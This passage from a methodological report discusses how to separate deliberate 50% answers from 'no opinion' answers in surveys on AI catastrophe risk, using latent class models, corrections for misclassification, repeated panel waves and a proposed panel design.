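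| Method | No opinion, thought little | No opinion, thought a lot | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 40% | 10% | 6.0 |
| Most likely class | 27% | 8% | 4.2 |
| Average posterior | 34% | 16% | 2.7 |
| Most likely class, corrected | 40% | 10% | 6.0 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of having no opinion in the first group by the odds in the second. Assigning each respondent to their most likely class understates the ratio because wrong assignments make the classes look more alike. Averaging the posteriors avoids all-or-nothing assignments but understates the ratio even more here, because the posteriors come from a model that leaves out thought as a predictor, which pulls both groups towards the overall share of 25%. Linzer and Lewis make the same comparison for the students and note that averaging the posteriors by grade group gives a biased estimate of the effect.

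The correction that Vermunt published in 2010 uses the error rates, which the analyst can calculate from the model in the first step. If π(x) is the true share with no opinion, the share that the analyst assigns to that class is

A(x) = 0.648 π(x) + 0.018 (1 − π(x)).

Among people who have thought little, A is 0.270, so π is (0.270 − 0.018) / (0.648 − 0.018) = 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.10 for people who have thought a lot. When a characteristic has many values, the analyst instead finds the a and b that make the assigned classes most probable, keeping the error rates fixed. The correction depends on the accuracy of those rates, which in turn depends on the first model being right.

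A two-step method avoids assigning respondents to classes. The first step again fits the latent class model without respondent characteristics. The second step holds the answer probabilities from that model fixed and estimates only a and b, using everyone's full set of answers. In simulations, this has been only slightly less precise than one-step estimation and a little more precise than the corrected three-step method. The margins of error in the second step must still account for the uncertainty in the first step's estimates.

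The two-step method seems the best default for a survey on AI catastrophe, because "no opinion" should mean the same thing whichever characteristics the analyst tries. The first step can also use a different, larger sample.

### An uncorrected example from Sweden

In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) used the three-step method without a correction. They surveyed 1,026 members of the Swedish public in 2024 and grouped them into classes by their answers to five questions about whether AI would lead to a very large increase in unemployment, a deterioration of democracy, better living standards, medical breakthroughs and superintelligent machines beyond human control. They called the three resulting classes optimists (46.7%), ambivalents (42.2%) and skeptics (11.2%).

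They then assigned each person to the most likely class and regressed class membership on education, gender, age and self-rated knowledge of AI. The odds of being an optimist rather than a skeptic were 2.56 times higher for people with higher education and 2.78 times higher for people who rated their knowledge of AI as good.

Based on the published class profiles, assigning each of the 32 possible sets of answers to its most likely class would misclassify about 40% of the skeptics, most of them as optimists. This calculation assumes that 11% of skeptics expect uncontrollable superintelligence, which makes the classes match the overall figure. For instance, one skeptic in five expects medical breakthroughs and none of the other four developments. Many optimists give the same answers, and the people who give them are all classified as optimists.

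Correcting these errors would raise the odds ratio for education from 2.56 to about 3.6, if we ignore the other predictors. The effect of education is therefore in the direction the paper reports, but probably larger. The researchers formed the classes with Linzer and Lewis's software, which could also have estimated the effects of education and knowledge in the same step.

The form offered only "will" and "will not", so people with no view had to either skip a question or choose one of the two. The analysis dropped anyone who skipped any of the five questions. Of those who remained, people with no view may well have answered "will not" to most questions, which would put them among the skeptics. Fors Connolly and colleagues suggest that this class may be either less informed or less convinced that AI matters. One would expect people with no view to have low education and little knowledge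 of AI, but these traits might also make someone sincerely doubtful.

### When a characteristic changes the belief

The standard model assumes that thinking about AI risk affects whether people have a view, but not what their view is. If thinking about AI risk also changes the answers of people who have a view (a *direct effect*), the posteriors can be badly wrong.

In the invented survey, 29% of the people who have thought little answer 50, compared with 13% of those who have thought a lot. In the model, this gap arises because far more people in the first group have no opinion. But the shares of fifties would be exactly the same if only 10% of each group had no opinion and 25% of the others who have thought little sincerely believed the risk is 50%. Someone who has thought little and answers 50 would then have a 21% posterior probability of having no opinion, instead of 83%.

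A second question, on an unrelated subject, helps with some explanations but not with others:

| Why people who have thought little give more fifties | 50 on extinction | 50 on the unrelated question | 50 on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of them have no opinion on anything | 29% | 29% | 15% |
| More of them sincerely believe 50% | 29% | 13% | 5% |
| More of them have no opinion on AI alone | 29% | 13% | 5% |

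The unrelated question can identify people who have no opinion on anything. But it can't distinguish people who sincerely believe their answer from people who have views on elections and inflation but none on AI, since we'd expect the same answers from both groups. To separate them, the survey needs other questions about AI that show whether someone has a view, regardless of what the view is. Two candidates are the range of probabilities a person considers reasonable and whether they call their number a guess.

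The analyst then has to assume that how much respondents have thought about the issue affects at least some of these answers only by changing whether they have an opinion. For example, among people with an opinion, those who have thought a lot and those who have thought little must be equally likely to give a range of 0 to 100, and the same must be true among people without one. This assumption could be wrong, since Irving's range of 10 to 90% came from years of thought, and other well-informed people may give wide ranges because they know how strongly the arguments conflict.

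Three yes/no questions and two groups of respondents give 14 independent proportions. The standard model has eight unknowns: two class shares and six answer probabilities. Allowing thought to have a direct effect on the extinction question adds two, one for each class, which leaves four proportions to check the model. The analyst can also compare the BIC with and without the direct effect.

Allowing direct effects on all three questions raises the number of unknowns to 14. The model then fits perfectly, but it amounts to analyzing each group separately, and nothing ensures that "no opinion" means the same thing in both groups.

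### Evidence on thought and familiarity

A comparison of two surveys shows that a respondent characteristic can strongly affect answers without being linked to ignorance. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard audience's mean was about three times the researchers', probably because of self-selection, differences in wording and answer format, and the two years between the surveys. If an analyst pooled the two samples and used attendance at the event to predict class membership, the standard model could misclassify much of the audience's concern as a lack of opinion.

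The evidence is mixed on whether AI researchers' answers depend on how much they have thought about the topic. Those who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as the whole sample. AI Impacts uses this to argue that worried people didn't produce the headline result by taking part in greater numbers, and it is good evidence for that claim.

The equal medians don't show that thought has no effect on the answers, because two effects could cancel out. Suppose 24% of those who had thought little answered 50% because they had no idea. For the group's median to be 5%, about two thirds of the others would have to have answered 5% or less. So the equal medians could mean that thought makes no difference, or that people who have thought little are both more likely to have no idea and less worried when they do have a view. Counting the answers of exactly 50% at each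 level of thought would be a better test.

Field's survey of 111 experts gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously, because those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people) at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Experts were also less inclined to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated the better they knew "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation.

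Many of the unfamiliar experts took a side, whereas one might expect experts with no opinion to choose the neutral midpoint. This suggests that familiarity is linked to the belief itself. But people with no opinion sometimes agree with whatever statement they see, which could explain part of the 41%.

The link is also weak. The correlation for instrumental convergence was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Safety researchers may account for much of the gap on turning AIs off. About 26 experts knew scalable oversight well, and about four of them agreed with the statement. If ten of the 26 were safety researchers and none of those ten agreed, the share among the other 16 would be 25%. In so small a group, the gap between 25% and 41% could easily be chance. We also don't know whether familiarity or worry came first, since people who worry about AI have more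 reason to read about it. Field also measured agreement with statements, not probabilities, so the results don't show how familiarity affects fifty-fifty answers.

If thinking more about the subject makes people more worried, the standard model may underestimate the difference between the two groups. Suppose that among people with a view, 4% of those who have thought little and 12% of those who have thought a lot answer 50. After a single answer of 50, the posterior probability that a respondent has no opinion would then be 91% for those who have thought little and 36% for those who have thought a lot, instead of 83% and 45%.

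In AI Impacts' question about thought, the example beside "a lot" is "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic". Someone who chooses a lower level may therefore be saying that they have no view of their own. An analyst could treat this answer as an indicator of the class rather than a predictor, but shouldn't use it as both.

### How many respondents the model needs

The effect of a characteristic is hard to estimate in a small survey. The table shows the range in which 95% of estimates would fall if the true odds ratio were 6, as in the invented survey. The calculation is for two groups of equal size, three questions and the corrected three-step method with known error rates.

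| Respondents | Range of estimated odds ratios |
|---|---|
| 89 | 1.1 to 31 |
| 200 | 2.0 to 18 |
| 655 | 3.3 to 11 |
| 1,321 | 3.9 to 9.2 |

The smallest sample is the size of the Harvard survey's main analysis, and the two largest match the numbers of answers to AI Impacts' 100-year and general questions in 2023. With 200 experts, the analyst could tell that thought has an effect but not whether the effect is small or large. The real ranges would be wider because the analyst must also estimate the error rates. A weaker effect, a smaller no-opinion class or a model that allows direct effects would each require more respondents.

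AI Impacts' survey is also smaller for this purpose than it looks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* explains that each participant saw a random subset of the questions, to keep the survey short. If an analyst combined the general extinction question with two others, each shown to a separately chosen random half of the participants, only about 330 of the 1,321 people would have seen all three. These gaps wouldn't bias the results, because the questions were assigned at random, and the model can still use the answers of people who saw only one or two of them. But someone who saw only the extinction question contributes little to separating the classes. A team that plans to use the model should therefore give every respondent the same few indicator questions and randomise the rest.

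## What repeated waves add

Most of the surveys described above ask each person the extinction question once. If a researcher answers 50% this year, 5% next year and 70% the year after, the 50% was probably not a settled belief. A colleague who answers 50% all three times may well mean it, but a survey that asked only in the first year would record the same answer for both.

### Opinion holders and guessers

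In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used repeated answers to estimate how many voters have real opinions. In his "black-and-white" model, some people hold an opinion and never change it, and the rest have none and pick an answer at random each time.

He tested the model on American voters who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *Nonattitudes* (Smith 1981), a review of the debate, reports that a person's answers in one wave predicted those in the next only weakly, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5. Yet the totals for and against hardly moved, so any real changes of mind must have cancelled out almost exactly. Answers four years apart also agreed about as well as answers two years apart. Real changes should add up over time, but someone who guesses afresh in each wave is as likely to match their first answer after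 four years as after two.

Suppose 40 people in 100 hold an opinion and the other 60 toss a coin in each wave. Between the first two waves, 30 people change sides, all of them coin-tossers. The 70 who don't change are the 40 opinion holders and the 30 coin-tossers who got the same result twice. Between the second and third waves, half of the 30 changers should change again, compared with 15 of the other 70, or 21%. If everyone instead had a 30% chance of changing sides each time, the figure would be 30% in both groups. The first two waves fit both explanations, so a third is needed to distinguish them.

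Converse's model predicted the third wave's results almost perfectly for a question about power and housing, and fairly closely for the others. Critics such as Christopher Achen argued that people had stable attitudes and that imprecise questions made their answers fluctuate. Similarly, a researcher who vaguely but consistently believes the risk of extinction is around 30% could write 20, 50 and 30 in successive surveys. Smith objects that both sides distinguish too sharply between having a firm opinion and having none, because many people fall in between.

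Hill and Kriesi (2001), in *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior*, tested an extended version of the model on a Swiss panel. Between December 1993 and autumn 1995, 669 people gave complete answers in four waves about six measures to reduce pollution from cars. *Opinion holders* stay on one side throughout and never say "no opinion". *Vacillating changers* answer each wave independently of the last. Hill and Kriesi added *durable changers*, who change sides or form an opinion once and then keep that opinion.

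| Measure | Opinion holders | Vacillating changers | Durable changers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 53% | 39% | 8% |
| CO2 tax | 40% | 53% | 7% |
| Large rise in petrol prices | 44% | 48% | 8% |
| Promotion of electric vehicles | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| Car-free zones | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| Parking restrictions | 37% | 58% | 5% |

Vacillating changers said "no opinion" only 2% to 7% of the time, so an analyst who looked for them by counting those answers would have missed nearly all of them. Their answers on electric vehicles were also uneven, with about 70% in favour and 24% against. People without a settled view can still lean one way, just as researchers with no idea how likely an AI catastrophe is may answer 5% rather than 50%.

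Four waves don't fully separate the groups. By these estimates, about a quarter of the vacillating changers would take the same side on electric vehicles all four times by chance, and those people would make up about a quarter of everyone who looks like an opinion holder. The strength of the answers helps tell the groups apart, since opinion holders chose "strongly" over "mildly" 57% to 68% of the time, depending on the measure, and vacillating changers 20% to 27%.

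Hill and Kriesi conclude that their results weaken the critics' argument that unstable answers come from flawed questions. But their model counts anyone who changes sides more than once as a vacillating changer, including a person with a mild, stable opinion who misreads the question in one wave. The critics could therefore still be right about some of that group.

### Why two waves are too few

Suppose that in an invented panel of 1,000 people, 200 answer 50% in each wave and 120 answer 50% in both of the first two. At least two explanations fit these figures exactly:

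| Explanation | 50 in any one wave | 50 in both of two waves | 50 in all three waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of people answer 50 with probability 0.6, and the rest never do | 200 | 120 | 72 |
| A ninth of people always answer 50, and the rest do so with probability 0.1 | 200 | 120 | 112 |

In the first row, all the 50% answers come from people who keep changing their answer, while in the second, more than half come from people who never change it. A third wave shows which row is closer to the truth.

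If nobody changes class and the answer probabilities stay constant, a model with two classes has three unknowns, as it does for a single yes-or-no question. The order of a person's answers then carries no information about their class, so only the number of fifties matters. Each wave therefore adds one independent figure, so two waves provide two figures for the three unknowns and three waves provide three.

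Three waves are therefore just enough to fit two classes, but they leave no spare data to check whether two is the right number. A model with three classes has five unknowns and needs five waves, unless the survey collects other evidence about each person. The order of the answers can still test whether the probabilities are constant. If they are, about as many people should answer 50 only in the first wave as only in the last.

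### Fifties in a row

In the next invented example, 5% of respondents hold a deliberate fifty and answer 50 with probability 0.9 in each wave. Another 25% have no opinion and answer 50 with probability 0.6, and the remaining 70% hold a different view and answer 50 with probability 0.02. The table shows the probability that a person belongs to each class, given various answers. The last row is based on the assumptions that people in the first and third classes answer 50 to each unrelated question with probability 0.08, and that people with no opinion on AI have none on those subjects either.

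| Answers | Deliberate fifty | No opinion | Another view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 once | 22% | 72% | 7% |
| 50 in three waves running | 40% | 60% | Under 1% |
| 50 in six waves running | 69% | 31% | Under 1% |
| 50, then another number, then 50 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 50 on extinction and on two unrelated questions | Under 1% | 99% | Under 1% |

Three fifties on the same question make a deliberate fifty more likely, while three fifties on different questions almost rule it out.

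However, each further 50 multiplies the odds of a deliberate fifty against no opinion by only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so it takes ten in a row to raise the probability of a deliberate fifty above 90%. AI Impacts has run only four waves since 2016. A single different answer is more informative, because it divides the odds by four.

The size of the change between waves also matters. A researcher who answers 50, 45 and 50 across three waves probably has a stable belief, unlike one who answers 50, 5 and 50. A panel study should use the actual numbers, because a model that only records whether each answer is 50 treats these two researchers the same.

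### When the habit persists

The example assumes that people with no opinion answer less consistently than people who deliberately answer fifty, but someone with no opinion may write "fifty-fifty" every year. If people with no opinion also answered 50 with probability 0.9, the probability that a person's fifty was deliberate would be 16% after one answer of 50 and 17% after six. Repeating the question would then barely help identify which group a person belonged to.

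Surveys of older Americans suggest that such habits exist. Kleinjans and van Soest analysed up to seven waves of the Health and Retirement Study, from 1994 to 2006, with 14,584 people. In their model, a person first decides whether to report a probability, decline to answer or give a "focal fifty", their term for an answer of 50 that expresses complete uncertainty. A person who reports a probability then rounds it to a multiple of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50.

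The belief behind the answer is a number that depends on characteristics such as age and health, a permanent personal component and a random component for each wave. The model cuts this number off at 0 and 100. The probability that someone answers 50 is then

P(50) = P(reports a probability) × Σ_r P(rounds to r) × P(belief within r/2 of 50) + P(focal fifty),

where r is the size of the rounding step. The tendencies to round, to decline and to give a focal fifty also have permanent personal components, and these can be correlated with one another.

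The model separates rounding from focal fifties by comparing the spikes in the answers. People who round to multiples of 50 should produce extra answers of 0 and 100 as well as 50. Coarse rounding can't explain a large spike at 50 if there are few answers of 0 and 100. The table shows the results for each question's latest available wave.

| Question | Answered 50 | Estimated focal fifties | No answer |
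|---|---|---|---|
| Health will limit work within ten years | 31.8% | 22.1% | 4.3% |
| Will work full-time after 62 | 14.7% | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Will receive an inheritance within ten years | 3.9% | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| Will leave at least $10,000 | 6.7% | Under 0.1% | 4.3% |

On the health question, about 70% of the fifties were focal. People with a college degree were about 8 percentage points less likely to give a focal fifty than otherwise similar people who had finished only high school. Across the four questions, people who tended not to answer also tended to give focal fifties, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.97. Kleinjans and van Soest take this as a sign of lasting uncertainty. The 0.97 is weak evidence because it comes from the question on leaving $10,000, where there were hardly any focal fifties. The 0.48, from the health question, is better evidence that focal fifties and non-answers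 often come from the same people.

The panel helps most with people who sometimes give a number other than 50. If someone answers 40, 50, 60, 50 and 50 over five waves, the fifties look like rounded beliefs, but if they answer 10, 50, 5, 50 and 50, the fifties look focal. If they answer 50 every time, a constant belief and a constant habit fit the answers equally well, and the model's classification depends mainly on its assumptions about how beliefs vary across people.

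Those assumptions could be wrong for AI catastrophe. In the model, the beliefs of otherwise similar people follow a single bell curve. If most AI researchers believe the risk is about 5% and a small group sincerely believes it is 50%, the curve may miss the small group, and the model would then count that group's answers as focal.

Kleinjans and van Soest extended the analysis to six questions in *Rounding, Focal Point Answers and Nonresponse to Subjective Probability Questions* (2014). Focal fifties again mattered for some questions, but accounting for rounding, focal fifties and missing answers did not greatly change the estimated distribution of beliefs. This is reassuring for questions about work and money, but it may not hold for extinction, where a few focal fifties can move the mean.

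*Survey response in probabilistic questions and its impact on inference* (de Bresser and van Soest, 2013) found fewer focal answers but the same persistence in a Dutch study of what employees expected their retirement income to be as a share of their earnings. Respondents rounded a lot, gave few uninformative focal answers, and tended to stick to one way of answering, especially if they gave focal answers. Accounting for these patterns made the links between people's characteristics and their expectations stronger. If AI researchers behave similarly, the same few people will answer 50% to mean "no idea" in every wave, and averaging several waves won't remove their effect.

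### Focal answers as non-additive beliefs

Answers that stay the same across waves can also be more accurate. Romm (2014), in *An interpretation of focal point responses as non-additive beliefs*, compared Americans' stated chances of working full-time after 62 with what they later did. More than 90% of those who had always said 100% and were still working at 61 worked past 62. Among people who had moved to 100% from another number and still said 100% at 61, the share was between 72% and 89%, depending on sex and marital status. Nearly everyone who had always said 0% was right, but 8% to 13% of those who had moved to 0% worked past 62.

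Romm therefore treats the persistent answers as ordinary probabilities and the late moves to 0 or 100 as *non-additive* beliefs. Ordinary probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, while non-additive beliefs need not. Romm writes such a belief as

v = 100 × δ × λ + (1 − δ) × μ,

where μ is an ordinary probability in percent, δ measures how little the person trusts it, and λ is the weight on certainty that the event will happen. With μ = 60, δ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the person answers 80%. If new information makes the person trust μ less and less, δ rises towards 1 and the answer moves to 100%. With λ = 0 it moves to 0%.

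Romm doesn't model 50% answers and counts them among the ordinary answers, because most earlier studies had attributed them to rounding. But the formula always gives 50% if δ = 1 and λ = 0.5, as in the extreme case Zimper describes. Asking about three mutually exclusive outcomes would reveal this.

Romm's evidence doesn't show that persistent fifties about extinction are accurate. People have much control over when they retire, so those who have always planned to stop at 62 can make their forecast come true. An AI researcher can't do that with extinction, and nobody can later check the answer against the outcome as Romm did.

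### Separating learning from noise

The latent class models so far keep each person in the same class for the whole study. In a panel that runs for years, some people with no opinion will form one. A *latent transition model* allows for this by letting people move between classes from one wave to the next. Lanza, Dziak and colleagues (2015), in *PROC LCA & PROC LTA Users' Guide*, the manual for a software package, describe three sets of unknowns:

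- δ(s) is the probability that a person starts in class s.
- τ(s′ | s) is the probability that someone in class s moves to class s′ by the next wave.
- ρ(y | s) is the probability that a member of class s gives answer y.

The probability of a person's answers over T waves is

P(y₁, …, y_T) = Σ δ(s₁) × ρ(y₁ | s₁) × τ(s₂ | s₁) × ρ(y₂ | s₂) × … × τ(s_T | s_T−1) × ρ(y_T | s_T),

where the sum covers every possible path through the classes. Characteristics such as how much a person has read about AI can predict both where they start and how likely they are to move.

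Suppose 30% of a panel start with no opinion, and in each wave a fifth of those who still have none form one and keep it. Nobody's opinion in this example is 50%. Respondents answer 50 with probability 0.6 while they have no opinion and 0.02 once they have one. The two respondents in the table both answer 50 three times out of six.

| Answers in six waves | No opinion, if nobody can change class | Has a view by the sixth wave, if people can form one |
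|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50, 5, 5, 5 | 99.9% | 89% |
| 50, 5, 50, 5, 50, 5 | 99.9% | 42% |

A model with fixed classes doesn't use the order of the answers, so it gives both people the same result. Under the transition model, the first person probably learned something around the fourth wave. The second person is harder to classify because the final 5 could be another guess or the start of a settled view, and a seventh wave would help show which.

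Two waves are too few if the survey asks a single yes-or-no question, because they provide only three independent proportions and a transition model with two classes has five unknowns. Two waves can be enough if each includes several indicators, such as whether the person gives a wide range or calls their number a guess.

Other changes in how people answer can look like learning in the model's results. Analysts usually assume that a class's answer probabilities are the same in every wave. If people with no opinion realize that 50% is an alarming answer and start writing 5% instead, the model will count many of them as having formed a view. Asking how wide a range of probabilities they consider reasonable could expose the error, because they would probably still accept almost any probability.

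### Repeated answers in AI surveys

AI Impacts' survey has run long enough to show trends, but its published comparisons treat the waves as a repeated cross-section, comparing the average answer in one year with the average in another. The median for the general extinction question was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, and the mean hardly moved. Researchers' views may have been stable, but we would see the same result if many individuals changed their answers at random, as Converse's voters apparently did.

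Some researchers who publish regularly at the same conferences have presumably answered more than one wave. If AI Impacts could link their answers with their consent, it would have a small panel at little cost. They would not be typical of all respondents, and few would have seen the same version of the extinction question each time. Still, even a hundred linked pairs would show how often someone who answers 50% in one wave answers 5% in a later one.

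LEAP follows the same people, but its questions change from wave to wave. The Forecasting Research Institute recently ran waves on robotics, the economy, security, AI research and timelines before one on catastrophic risk in May 2026, and planned the next on the benefits of AI. This variety helps identify people who answer 50 to everything, but unless the institute repeats the catastrophe question, it doesn't show whether a panellist who answered 50% would give the same answer again.

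LEAP's individual answers can still reveal some 50% answers that mean "don't know" within a single wave. The institute divided each panellist's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. Someone who answers 50% to both has a ratio of 100%, as though all the risk came from AI. The experts' median ratio was 67% assuming rapid AI progress, so such answers would raise it.

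In a Delphi study, people answer the same questions several times, but the repeats are not independent. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Before the second and third rounds, they showed the experts how others had answered and why, and the form already contained each expert's earlier answers. An expert who had spread 100% evenly over the five severity levels could leave the numbers alone without reconsidering them, and another might change them only to be closer to the group. Only the first round therefore shows what experts thought before seeing the other answers.

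The later rounds could still help identify weak beliefs. The study's data are public, so an analyst could check whether experts who spread their probability evenly in the first round moved further towards the group than others. If so, many of them probably had little basis for their first answer.

### Dropout, practice and real changes of belief

Panels lose members, and those who leave may have fewer opinions than those who stay. In the Swiss study, 1,062 people answered the first two waves, but only 669 gave complete answers in all four. Hill and Kriesi report much the same results from separate analyses that modeled the missing answers. Of the 272 experts in the Delphi study, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

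Suppose a quarter of a panel has no opinion, and a quarter of this group leaves after each wave, compared with a tenth of everyone else. By the sixth wave, only 12% of the remaining members have no opinion, although nobody's views have changed. An analyst comparing the first and last waves would see a smaller share of fifties and might conclude that the experts had made up their minds.

Lanza and colleagues' software treats missing answers as missing at random, given the answers people did provide. This assumption fails if, among people with the same past answers, those without a view are more likely to leave the survey. An analyst can instead let the probability of leaving depend on the class, so that dropping out counts as evidence of having no view, though people also leave because they are busy.

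Answering the first questionnaire can also make people consider the subject and form a clearer opinion by the second, which researchers call a *Socratic effect*. The Swiss durable changers showed a pattern of this kind. If their changes had been spread evenly, a third would have come between the first and second waves. Hill and Kriesi estimate that 59% did on speed limits, 75% on petrol prices and 88% on the CO2 tax. The public debate at the time may have contributed, because people could have learned about these subjects from the news between waves.

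People may also change their minds for good reasons. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares answers from just before and just after the Harvard event, which lasted about an hour. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 chose the same range of probabilities again, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. If the downward moves were random, and random moves go up as often as down, then about 6 of the upward moves were random too and the other 23 or so probably came from the event. Those people may have been persuaded, or they may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

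The people who already knew the arguments well changed their answers least. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60% gave a higher answer afterwards and nobody gave a lower one, while eight of the ten self-described experts didn't change their answers. A person's first answer didn't significantly predict whether it would change, which is weak evidence against the idea that people who chose "roughly a coin flip" without a view are the easiest to persuade. The sample was only 89 people, and the test may not detect an effect limited to the middle of the scale.

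Most panels have months between waves, so events can change beliefs without persuasion by the organisers. On 12 June 2026, two days after the LEAP survey on risk closed, the American government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this didn't count as restricting a release, because the models were already out. Still, a panellist who had given a 50% chance of such a restriction by 2030 might reasonably give a different number a month later, and we couldn't tell from the change whether the 50% had been a guess.

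### A panel that would settle the matter

A panel could separate most deliberate 50% answers from those that mean "no idea" by varying the question in ways that should change a real estimate but not a habitual answer of 50%. For example, it could ask about the next 100 years in one wave and the next 10 years in another. With months between the questions, respondents can't easily compare them and adjust the second answer to look consistent.

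A suitable design would follow 2,000 AI researchers for three years, with a wave every six months:

- Every wave asks for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years in odd-numbered waves and within 10 years in even-numbered ones. A random half of the panel gets the opposite order, so that events in a particular month don't affect only one version.
- Each version keeps exactly the same wording throughout. Even the Health and Retirement Study didn't always manage this. As Kleinjans and van Soest document, interviewers began telling people in 1998 to include property and valuables when they estimated the chance of leaving $10,000.
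- The form includes the range and follow-up questions from the model questionnaire above. It never shows earlier answers or other people's.
- Each wave includes three new questions on unrelated subjects, which reveal people who write 50 whatever the topic.
- A random fifth of the panel answers the same extinction question again after three weeks. Real beliefs should change little in that time, so the differences give an estimate of noise. Larger differences over a year are a sign of real change.
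- Each wave also questions a few hundred new people. If their answers differ from those of the long-standing members, practice or dropout has probably affected the panel.
- Members report how much they have read and thought about AI risk since the previous wave, so that the analyst can test whether this predicts who forms a view.

If a tenth of the members left after each wave, 1,181 would remain for the sixth. At $50 each, which is what AI Impacts paid for a questionnaire, the main interviews would cost about $470,000 over the six waves. The repeat interviews and new recruits would add to that.

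The table shows how an analyst might read the answers of four invented members.

| 100-year answers | 10-year answers | Unrelated questions | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | 15, 10, 15 | Various numbers | Deliberate fifty |
| 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 | Mostly 50 | Habitual no-idea fifty |
| 50, 5, 70 | 20, 50, 1 | Various numbers | No settled view on AI |
| 50, 10, 10 | 50, 2, 2 | Various numbers | Had no view at first, then formed one |

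Some members would still be hard to classify. Someone who answers 50% for both periods in every wave, but varies their answers to unrelated questions, may expect the next decade to settle the outcome or may default to 50 only on questions about AI. Their range, their description of the number and a short written explanation would help distinguish the two. For example, someone who writes that the outcome depends on decisions governments will take by 2030 has a reason for giving the same number twice.
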